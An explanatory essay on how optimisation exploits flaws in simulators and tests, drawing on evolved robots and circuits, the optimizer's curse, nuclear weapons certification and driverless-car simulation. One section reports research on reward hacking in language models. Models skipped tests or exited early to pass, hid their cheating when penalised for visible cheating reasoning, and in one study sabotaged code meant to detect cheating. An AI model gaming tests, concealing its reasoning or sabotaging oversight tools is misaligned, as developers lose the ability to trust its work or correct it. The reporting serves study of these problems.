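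Some designs exploited the scoring rule rather than errors in the simulated physics. When Sims rewarded his simulated animals for their average speed over the ground, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. A real tower would also move fast while falling, so more accurate physics would not have fixed the problem.

Charles Ofria was studying self-copying computer programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Programs evolved that responded to the inputs used in the test by not copying at all. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, programs evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking how fast the programs copied themselves in their normal environment.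 Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, whereas Ofria's programs evolved a similar response to testing through random changes and selection, without anyone intending it.

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often evolution exploits simulator errors. It probably also favours errors that are easy to notice. Anyone watching a video can see that a swimmer is moving impossibly fast, but if the same error made a plausible swimmer 10 per cent faster, the swimmer would probably look like a good design.

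### Circuits that used what a simulator would leave out

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit without a simulator. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he loaded each candidate onto a real chip whose connections a computer could rearrange. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone using at most 100 of the chip's cells and no clock or other timing component. Many people thought this was impossible. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

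The algorithm tested 50 candidates in each generation, playing ten half-second tones to each. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly. Only 32 of its cells mattered. A few of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson fixed their values. He suspected they affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. An ordinary logic simulator treats each cell as a switch that affects only the cells wired to it, so in simulation those few cells would have had no effect on the output.

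Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited manufacturing quirks of that chip. In Thompson's own tests, however, it worked over the 10-degree range of temperatures it had evolved in, and made occasional errors when he warmed it with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he moved it to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by only about 7 per cent, and another circuit from the final generation was already within 0.1 per cent of perfect there. To get a more robust circuit, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips, each held at a different temperature.

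Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Since a random set of transistors almost never oscillates, the score also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily because they had become radio receivers. They used the copper tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers.

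Even some of the real oscillators depended on their surroundings. A few stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. When the researchers simulated the oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, the simulated versions did not oscillate.

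Unlike Sims's swimmers, these circuits worked in reality but would have failed in a simulator. They also show that a design can pass a real test only because of conditions in the room where it was tested.

### Why the best score is too good

Searching through many designs makes the sim-to-real gap worse even if the simulator has no bugs and its errors favour no particular kind of design. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, somebody estimates the value of three options that are all really worth zero. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. But the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a person who picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average.

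In a search, the designs also differ in true quality. Call a design's true quality Q and the simulator's error E, so that its score is S = Q + E. Suppose that Q and E are independent and that both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a design scores s, then its quality and its error must add up to s. Since Q and E have the same distribution, neither is likely to be the larger, so on average each contributes s/2. More generally, if the standard deviations are σ_Q and σ_E, the average true quality of a design that scores s is

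s × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²).

If both standard deviations are 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54, so the highest score among 10 designs averages about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2, and that design's true value averages about 1.1. The highest of 10,000 draws averages 3.85, so the highest score among 10,000 designs averages about 5.4, and that design's true value averages about 2.7.

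The larger search finds a better design, but that design's score overstates its true quality by 2.7 instead of 1.1. If a design needs a true quality of at least 3 to be safe, one that scores 5.4 has about a two in three chance of falling short, even though its score is well above 3.

An engineer who knows the size of both standard deviations can correct for this by halving every score. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler used a more general version of this correction, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Halving the scores gives a more accurate estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't change which design wins. And for a new kind of design, the engineer may not know how large the simulator's errors are. In 2007, Smith and Winkler published a correction for an error in the simulation model they had used to calculate some of the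 expected disappointments, although the general pattern held.

Larger simulator errors raise the top score but lead to a worse design being selected. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the design selected from 10,000 scores about 12.2, but its true value is only about 1.2.

Errors can also be heavy-tailed, meaning very large ones are much more common than in a bell curve. A bug like Feldt's has this effect. Suppose one design in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 20 points to its score. A search through 10 designs will probably include none that trigger it, and the winner will be worth about 1.1 as before. A search through 10,000 will include about ten that do, and these will take the top places. The winner is the best of those ten, which scores about 22 but is still worth about 1.1, so testing a thousand times as many designs has gained nothing.

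An evolutionary algorithm is likely to do worse than this because it doesn't draw each design independently. Once one design triggers a bug, the algorithm copies that design, and soon much of the population may depend on the same bug.

### Making the simulator less reliable on purpose

One remedy is to add noise to the simulator, because real sensors give slightly different readings each time, while simulated ones can be perfectly steady. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, in simulations with no noise, with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and with twice as much. They ran the controllers on the real robot and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The average scores for avoiding obstacles were 6.2 with no noise, 8 with realistic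 noise and 6.8 with double noise. For moving towards a light, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4.

The researchers gave the marks themselves, and each average covers only five controllers, but the individual failures make the pattern easier to believe. One controller evolved without noise circled the simulated room by turning exactly 90 degrees at a time. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off course and hit things. Another controller, evolved with double noise, needed the extra noise to push its sensor readings over a threshold and make the robot move forward. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

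Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that a simulator doesn't have to be accurate if a design cannot rely on the parts that are wrong. He modelled only the few features the robot needed for its task and changed everything else at random from one trial to the next. The changes had to come between trials because controllers could evolve to rely on noise that was always there. He also slightly varied the features he modelled, so that the controllers would still work if his model was a little inaccurate.

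Jakobi's robot had to drive down a corridor, notice which side a light was on, and turn to that side at a T-junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall, instead of simulating the junction. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that part of the wall vary unpredictably. The simulator took about 300 lines of code. Evolution took about four hours, while the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. The evolved controller performed the task satisfactorily in all 60 real trials, including 20 in a corridor narrower than any used in simulation.

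This is an excellent result for such a crude simulator, but Jakobi had to know in advance which features mattered. He also accepted that his method stops evolution from using anything the programmer hasn't thought of, such as the effects Thompson's circuit used. If the programmer varies too much in the simulator, no controller evolves.

Another remedy is to find out where the simulator is wrong. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, did this with a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers. The best gaits in simulation covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds. On the real robot, the same gaits covered only 411 millimetres, mostly because the simulator was bad at predicting how the feet would slip. But in 5,500 trials on the real robot, the researchers found many other gaits that worked well both there and in simulation.

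Their method, called the transferability approach, rewards a gait both for the distance it covers in simulation and for how closely the real robot is likely to match the simulation. A second program predicts the match by learning from trials on the real robot, which tries the most unusual gait in the population every 20 generations. With about ten real trials, the method found gaits that covered similar distances in simulation and reality. On the real robot, these gaits outperformed those from every other method the researchers tried, including evolution directly on the robot with 20 trials. The method gives up some performance to avoid gaits that the simulator can't predict. It also needs real trials, so it would not suit a replicator.

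Machine-learning researchers later used a version of Jakobi's idea called domain randomisation, which means varying a simulator's settings widely during training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. They reasoned that with enough variety, the real world would look like one more variation. The network located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurate enough for a robot arm to pick them up from clutter.

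Two years later, OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that made the simulated environments more varied and difficult as the hand improved. The real hand solved a half-scrambled cube in about 60 per cent of attempts, but a fully scrambled one in only about 20 per cent.

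By 2025 training in varied simulations had become routine for walking robots. That December, Younggyo Seo and colleagues reported that they could train a humanoid robot to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics card, while varying its physical properties, the terrain and the pushes it received. Simulation was less dominant in training robots to handle objects, where contact and friction are hard to model. Abhiram Maddukuri and colleagues found in 2025 that adding simulated examples to real ones improved robots' performance on real tasks by 38 per cent on average. Some laboratories had also begun to test robots in world models, which are simulators learned from data.

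### Language models that pass the tests without doing the task

Evolved software exploited its tests long before language models could write programs. One system in Lehman and colleagues' collection, GenProg, evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored each repair by the tests it passed. Given a faulty sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only that no numbers were out of order. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave full marks to every candidate.

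Developers now train language models in a similar way. The model attempts a task in a training environment, a program scores the result, and training reinforces the behavior that led to a high score. For programming tasks, the score usually comes from a set of tests meant to check whether the software would work for a user. If the tests have a fault, training can reward the model for exploiting it.

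In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described this happening during the training of a reasoning model. The model found that it could make a program exit with a success signal before all the tests had run. It also found a way to skip tests. Both tricks became widespread during training, and the researchers had to fix the environments. Another model could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. But when the researchers trained the first model to avoid reasoning that looked like cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. As in Ofria's experiment, selecting against visible signs of a behaviour had partly favoured hiding it.

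Researchers can measure cheating more easily if they plant the fault themselves. In October 2025 Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version. Hiding the tests from models almost eliminated the cheating, which suggests that they were mostly exploiting what they could see. Because the tasks were designed to be impossible to do honestly, the 76 per cent figure doesn't show how often GPT-5 cheated on ordinary work.

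Sims's swimmers could not use their trick outside the simulator, because real water does not provide free energy. A language model's tricks can work in real software projects, which also have tests that a program can skip. Learning to cheat can also affect a model's other behaviour. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways of cheating on programming tests, then trained it in real environments that they knew it could exploit. After it learned to cheat, it behaved badly in ways that the training had not rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

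Fixing the environments would prevent this, but only for known faults. The researchers also told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still exploited them almost every time, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

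## Nuclear weapons certified without test explosions

The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992, but its weapons designers must still advise the president every year on whether the weapons would work. They rely on computer codes, experiments on parts, and the records of more than a thousand earlier explosions. They have had no full trials since then to check their simulations against, whereas Mouret and colleagues needed about ten trials on a real robot to learn which simulated gaits they could trust.

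Most of the work is making sure that a weapon would explode with the intended force. A weapon cleared by mistake would usually be a dud, which is less alarming than an escaped replicator. But in 1954, when designers could still test, one weapon exploded with far more force than they had predicted.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded an experimental hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The bomb yielded 15 megatons and is still the largest American nuclear explosion.

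The usual explanation is that the designers ignored lithium-7, one of two kinds of lithium in the bomb's fuel. Neutrons easily turn the other kind, lithium-6, into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. But a fast neutron can also split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The records seem to fit this explanation. A Los Alamos paper published on the day of the test gave a probability for one form of the lithium-7 reaction that was less than a sixth of the figure the laboratory adopted for tritium production that July.

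Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the explanation false. Modern codes at Los Alamos, where both work, show that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield. Lawrence Livermore, the other US nuclear design laboratory, got similar results with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the 1954 calculations were wrong about how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but they say the real reason may never be fully understood. The lithium data really were poor, but correcting them would still have left the forecast far too low.

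Fallout reached three inhabited atolls within hours and overexposed about 665 people to radiation. It also fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The public outcry helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

According to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), the wrong yield forecast was not the main cause of the harm. Eleven days before the test, Los Alamos sent the organisers its calculated upper limit of 15 megatons. They used that limit to plan how to protect people, and used the best estimate only for equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, kept aircraft at a distance based on his own, even higher limit, which may have saved lives.

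Even at the predicted yield, Bravo's cloud would have been large enough to contaminate the atolls. A 7-megaton test the following month produced one nearly as large. The organisers had allowed for a large error in the yield and judged that no fallout should reach Rongelap, the worst placed of the inhabited atolls. But they had apparently not allowed for the normal error in wind forecasts. The important high-altitude winds blew about 10 degrees off the forecast, which was well within that error.

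Five weeks after Bravo, Livermore tested a device called Koon, which it expected to yield about 1 megaton. It yielded only 0.11 megatons, because neutrons from its first stage had heated the second stage too early. The result showed that another planned device would fail too, so the organisers cancelled its test. The United States stopped test explosions in 1992, so its designers can no longer find mistakes this way.

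### Margin and uncertainty

A modern American warhead has two stages. Chemical explosives compress the plutonium in the first stage, the primary, and start a nuclear explosion. Energy from the primary then sets off the secondary, which usually produces most of the yield.

The codes from the testing era left out some of the physics or got it wrong. Goodwin and Juzaitis, who ran weapons work at Livermore and Los Alamos, write in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2006) that designers often inserted arbitrary multipliers to make the output match their tests. According to the paper, these codes worked best for designs that fell between ones already tested. Since the tests stopped, the laboratories have built much faster computers and codes that rely less on such multipliers.

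Researchers also implode mock primaries, made with a substitute for the plutonium, and take X-ray pictures of them. In other experiments, they use explosives to shock amounts of real plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction. They also take some warheads apart each year to look for signs of ageing. These experiments check parts of the calculation, but none checks a whole nuclear explosion.

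The laboratories judge whether a warhead would work by comparing its margin with its uncertainty. In *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) explain the idea with a petrol engine. The fuel burns only if the spark is strong enough, and increasing the spark beyond that threshold makes almost no difference. Engineers call the sudden drop in performance near the threshold a cliff. The secondary has a similar cliff because it needs a minimum yield from the primary.

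The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 review, defines the margin M as V − T. V is the best estimate of the primary's yield at the low end of its normal range, and T is the best estimate of the smallest yield that will set off the secondary. The uncertainty U is how far the true yield might fall below V plus how far the true threshold might lie above T.

The real figures are secret, so suppose that V is 10 units and T is 7. The primary might yield 0.6 units less than expected, and the secondary might need 0.4 more. Then

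M/U = (10 − 7) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 3.

Even if both errors are as large as the laboratory thinks credible, the primary yields 9.4 units, 2 more than the 7.4 the secondary needs. Tritium gas boosts the primary's yield, but half the tritium decays about every 12 years. If this decay lowers the yield by a quarter of a unit each year, the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) falls to 2 after four years. Engineers can use this kind of calculation to decide when to replace the gas.

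The ratio needed for safety depends on what U means. If U is the largest error that could possibly occur, any ratio above 1 is enough. If U is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, a ratio of 3 leaves about a 0.13 per cent chance of failure. The same ratio can be far less safe if the errors are heavy-tailed. For example, if they follow a Lorentzian curve with half-width U, the chance of failure is about 10 per cent.

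The National Academies found that the laboratories had not agreed on whether U meant one standard deviation or two. Eardley and colleagues add that data on the nuclear parts are too few to measure the shape of the curve, so experts estimate it with the help of simulations. The ratio is useful for tracking one warhead as it ages or for deciding which part needs work, but it doesn't directly give the probability that the warhead will explode.

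It also matters whether errors affect one warhead or all of them. The National Academies compare two imaginary stockpiles. In the first, manufacturing is loose and only 90 per cent of the warheads work. In the second, the warheads are practically identical, and the designers are 90 per cent sure that they all work. Using two warheads raises the chance of at least one explosion to 99 per cent in the first stockpile, but leaves it at 90 per cent in the second. A mistake in a simulation code creates the second kind of doubt, because every warhead of the same design depends on the same calculation.

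The United States has not exploded a nuclear warhead since 1992, so nobody knows how often certification without test explosions would approve a defective one. Designers can check whether today's simulation codes reproduce the results of old tests, and the most helpful are those that gave an unexpected yield or none at all. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) that only a few tests had been designed to measure the uncertainties in a particular part of the explosive package.

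### Staying close to tested designs

A code's match with past tests is much better evidence that it will be accurate for a design similar to the tested ones than for a new one. Suppose a part's real output is the square of its size, but the code models it as a straight line. Designers adjust the line until it matches tests at sizes 1 and 2, where the outputs are 1 and 4. At size 1.5 the code predicts 2.5 instead of 2.25, an error of 11 per cent. At size 4 it predicts 10 instead of 16. The designers cannot detect this larger error from the test data, because the code fits both tests perfectly.

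Interpolation means predicting a result between tested cases, and extrapolation means predicting one beyond them. In the 2000s the government considered building a Reliable Replacement Warhead without testing it. Livermore's version started from tested designs and raised the primary's yield to increase the margin. Livermore could do this because the military had relaxed its demand for a light warhead with a high yield.

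The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify such a warhead if it was close to tested designs and its M/U ratios were above about 3. It called interpolation "highly preferable to extrapolation". But the laboratories had no agreed measure of closeness. A warhead also has more than one cliff. For example, adding plutonium can raise the primary's yield but also make an accidental nuclear explosion more likely if the chemical explosive goes off at a single point.

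The reviewers suggested designing an experiment that was expected to fail and checking that it did, much like planting a fault to see whether a simulator detects it. They also found that the experimental plan for Livermore's warhead assumed success and left too little room to investigate surprises. Congress stopped funding the programme before anyone built the warhead. A newer programme, the W93, also uses nuclear components based on tested designs.

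One famous exception is the Hiroshima bomb, which the United States dropped without having tested its design, and which worked. The National Academies say designers at the time could predict yields to within a factor of two, which they call remarkable given the lack of test data. An error that large would not be acceptable today. The prediction for the Bravo test was off by slightly more than a factor of two, even though its designers had nine more years of experience.

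Goodwin and Juzaitis expected the new codes to make extrapolation more trustworthy too. The best public evidence on this comes from a laser laboratory.

### Two forecasts of ignition

Researchers can use the National Ignition Facility at Livermore to check closely related codes against very small fusion explosions. Its lasers heat the inside of a metal can, which gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel. The main goal was ignition, in which the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver.

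The forecasts relied partly on an earlier laser, Nova, which delivered 30 kilojoules. As Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* explains, modellers extrapolated to about 60 times that energy and predicted that 1.8 megajoules would ignite the fuel. The ignition campaign ended in September 2012 without achieving its goal. The fuel had reached only about half the predicted compression, and fusion had produced between a tenth and a third of the predicted number of neutrons.

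Ten months before the deadline, Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* reported that the best experiments had produced only 20 per cent of the predicted yield, even after researchers made arbitrary corrections to the simulations. A Department of Energy review found nothing systematically wrong with the laser. The targets did not behave as the codes had predicted: less energy reached the capsule, the fuel imploded too slowly, and material from the capsule's shell mixed into the fuel.

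Researchers then added newly identified effects to their models, which brought the simulations much closer to the results of past experiments (Osolin, 2015, *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies*). They still couldn't predict when the facility would achieve ignition. Early predictions had put the energy needed at 1 megajoule. By July 2022, estimates had risen to between 5 and 10 megajoules, according to *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022). Five months later, the facility achieved ignition with about 2.1 megajoules.

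One group at Livermore did better by using past experiments to estimate how badly the next one might go. They trained a neural network on a large set of simulations to imitate the slow physics code quickly. They used data from earlier shots to estimate how uneven the implosions had been and how much shell material had mixed into the fuel. Then they applied the same range of flaws to the new design and calculated how often it would still ignite.

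A week before the successful shot, the estimated chance of ignition was around 50 per cent, according to Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives 50.2 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for the design that had set the previous record in August 2021. The team published a higher figure in *Science* in 2025, which Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports as 74 per cent. On 5 December 2022 the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, about one and a half times the laser energy.

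A single success can't show that 50 per cent was the right forecast, but it is modest evidence that the group correctly judged the new design to be better. Success was about three times as likely if the chance was 50.2 per cent as if it was still 17.3 per cent. This forecast was also easier to make than the earlier one, which had extrapolated sixtyfold from the results on Nova. The new shot had a slightly thicker capsule than the August 2021 record shot and used about 8 per cent more laser energy.

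The laser modellers used good physics and powerful computers to extrapolate, but they were wrong by a wide margin and did not know it until they ran the experiments. This does not show that existing warheads are faulty, because the weapons codes had been fitted to full-scale nuclear explosions, while the laser modellers had no comparable record of ignition experiments.

### Should the United States test again?

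On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War (the Pentagon) to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis", because other countries were testing theirs. Some people thought he meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in their podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy tests the weapons, and already does so in many ways. A few days after the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

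Some of Trump's allies had already argued that simulation was not enough. In 2024 Robert O'Brien, his former national security adviser, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should test new nuclear weapons in the real world and not just with computer models. One technical argument for this is that a single explosion could reveal an unnoticed code mistake affecting every warhead of one type, whereas more runs of the same code might not. Goodwin and Juzaitis warned that the laboratories should expect a major surprise in the stockpile every few years. The people who remember real tests are also retiring, and a designer who was 30 at the last one is now 64.

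For more than thirty years, the US weapons laboratories have dealt with ageing parts and unexpected problems without a test explosion, and they have not called for one in their annual assessments. A test would check only one type of warhead under one set of conditions. It would also harm diplomacy. The experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. China has carried out only 45 nuclear tests, so it would probably learn more from each new one than the United States would.

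The two sides are partly talking about different weapons. The case for simulation is strong for warheads already in the stockpile, because designers exploded versions of them before 1992 and have made mostly small changes since. O'Brien wrote about new weapons, and he is probably right that computer models are not enough for a design far from any tested one. But the government can avoid that problem by staying close to designs it has tested, as it plans to do with the W93.

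By early October 2026 the United States had not announced a nuclear test explosion. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. The agency said it wanted to get better at detecting small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the experiment imitated a nuclear test muffled by a large underground space, which is how China is accused of testing in secret. Six days later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites.

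## Driverless cars and billions of simulated miles

Unlike weapons designers, makers of driverless cars can run as many real trials as they like, but fatal crashes are rare. In 2013 Americans had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles they drove, so a driverless car could be several times as deadly as a human driver and still go millions of miles without killing anyone. Developers therefore do most of their driving in simulation. By February 2026 Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads with nobody at the wheel, and billions of miles in simulation.

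### How far a car must drive to prove itself

Suppose a car has a probability p of causing a death in any one mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, a developer needs a clean run so long that a car with rate p would have only a 5 per cent chance of managing it:

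(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Equivalently, p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100.

Two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this calculation to the human death rate:

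n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If there is one death, reaching the same confidence takes about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles to measure its death rate to within 20 per cent, and that about 96 people would die during those miles.

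By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver and had been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. Crash statistics include such cases regardless of who is to blame.

The formula also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a discussion quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). But driverless cars change with every software release. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to Government Technology. On 20 August, the company released software that could drive past a stopped school bus, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety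 Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The first 100 million miles could not have revealed this defect because it was introduced in the next release.

### What a simulated mile is worth

A developer with enough computers can quickly simulate 275 million miles of driving and repeat them for every release, but those miles can't simply go into the formula.

One reason is that simulated miles may not be independent. If a developer replays the same 10-mile drive a million times with the same software, the car has logged 10 million miles but faced only one set of situations. Another reason is that the simulator may leave something out. Suppose that once in every 10 million real miles, a car meets a situation the simulator lacks and always kills someone there. A billion simulated miles without a death would seem to show that the rate is below 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles.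 The real rate would be at least 10, about nine times the rate for human drivers.

Simulated trials are more useful when developers count situations instead of miles. The overall death rate per mile is a sum over all the situations a car can meet:

rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here w is how often a situation occurs per mile, and p is the chance that the car kills someone in that situation. Suppose another driver runs a red light in front of the car once every 100,000 miles, and the developer wants to show that the car causes a death in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these encounters. By the rule of three, that takes 3,000 encounters without a death. The car would have to drive 300 million miles on the road to have that many encounters, but a simulator can stage them in an afternoon.

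The developer still needs real driving to find out how often people run red lights. The 3,000 simulated drivers must also vary in speed, timing and visibility as much as real ones do, and the sum covers only the listed situations. Robotics researchers have corrected for a simulator's errors with statistical methods that combine simulated trials with a few real ones.

### Replayed, reactive and generated traffic

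The simplest way to get realistic situations is to record them. Waymo's cars store what their sensors detect, so engineers can replay an old drive with new software in control. The streets, the weather and the other drivers' unusual decisions all come from the real drive.

The replay becomes less realistic as soon as the new software drives differently from the old software. If it brakes earlier, a recorded van behind it keeps going at its recorded speed and hits it from behind. A real van driver would probably have braked, so this crash is a false alarm. Replays can also make unsafe software look safe. A cyclist who gave way to the old software will give way again, even if the new software approaches in a way that would have made the real cyclist carry on.

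Engineers can replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react. These are usually neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. In 2023 Nico Montali and colleagues at Waymo described a public contest for such models. Each entry produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds of a real scene, and it scores well if what actually happened looks likely given those versions. The contest tests how well a model imitates ordinary traffic, but it is a much weaker test of how well the model imitates drunk drivers, because the recordings contain so few of them.

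Simulated camera images can also be unreliable. Some simulators rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions, but the images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the real cameras never recorded the street from there. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that avoids this problem. It predicts what the car's sensors would detect after each action, generating both camera images and the distance measurements of lidar, a laser sensor. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large and varied set of videos.

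An engineer can steer the simulated car along a new route, move other road users, or type a description of the scene. Waymo showed simulations of its cars encountering a tornado, an elephant, a lorry facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The system can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have picked up.

This greatly improves the variety of tests, since engineers can simulate an encounter with an elephant without waiting for a car to meet one. It is less clear how accurate the scenes are. A model can learn from videos of floods what water looks like, but the videos seldom show how deep it is or at what depth a particular car stalls. To trust a pass, an engineer would need to know how often Waymo's software behaves the same way in a generated scene as in a matching real one, and Waymo's announcement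 gives no figures for this.

### Seventy-two fatal crashes

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Waymo was running a driverless service there by the time of the study. The researchers obtained usable records for 91 of the crashes. They then excluded crashes in which it made no sense to test the software, such as those on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, which left 72.

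An outside engineering firm, which did not know the work was for Waymo, used police reports, photographs and similar evidence to reconstruct how each vehicle had moved before the impact. The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations the software replaced the initiator, whose unexpected move began the crash, and in 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react.

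If the original driver was speeding and the software keeps to the limit, the software reaches the junction a few seconds later and avoids the crash only because of the timing. The researchers therefore worked out where the two vehicles' paths would cross and started the software at a point from which it would get there at the same time as the other vehicle if it didn't react. This point was far enough back that the software's sensors couldn't yet detect the danger. The other driver never braked or swerved, which made the test harder. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

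In the initiator's role, the software avoided all 52 crashes. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 and made four less severe. In one of those four, a car turned left across its path, and the software cut the impact speed from 39 to 13 miles an hour and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The other three were unchanged because in each, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

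The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because many of the initiators had run red lights or drifted out of their lanes, and software that obeys traffic lights and keeps to its lane avoids those crashes almost by definition. Even if the simulator was perfect, we could conclude only that the failure rate in crashes like these is below about 6 per cent (3/52, by the rule of three). The responder results are more informative. In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided, the software didn't need to brake or steer hard.

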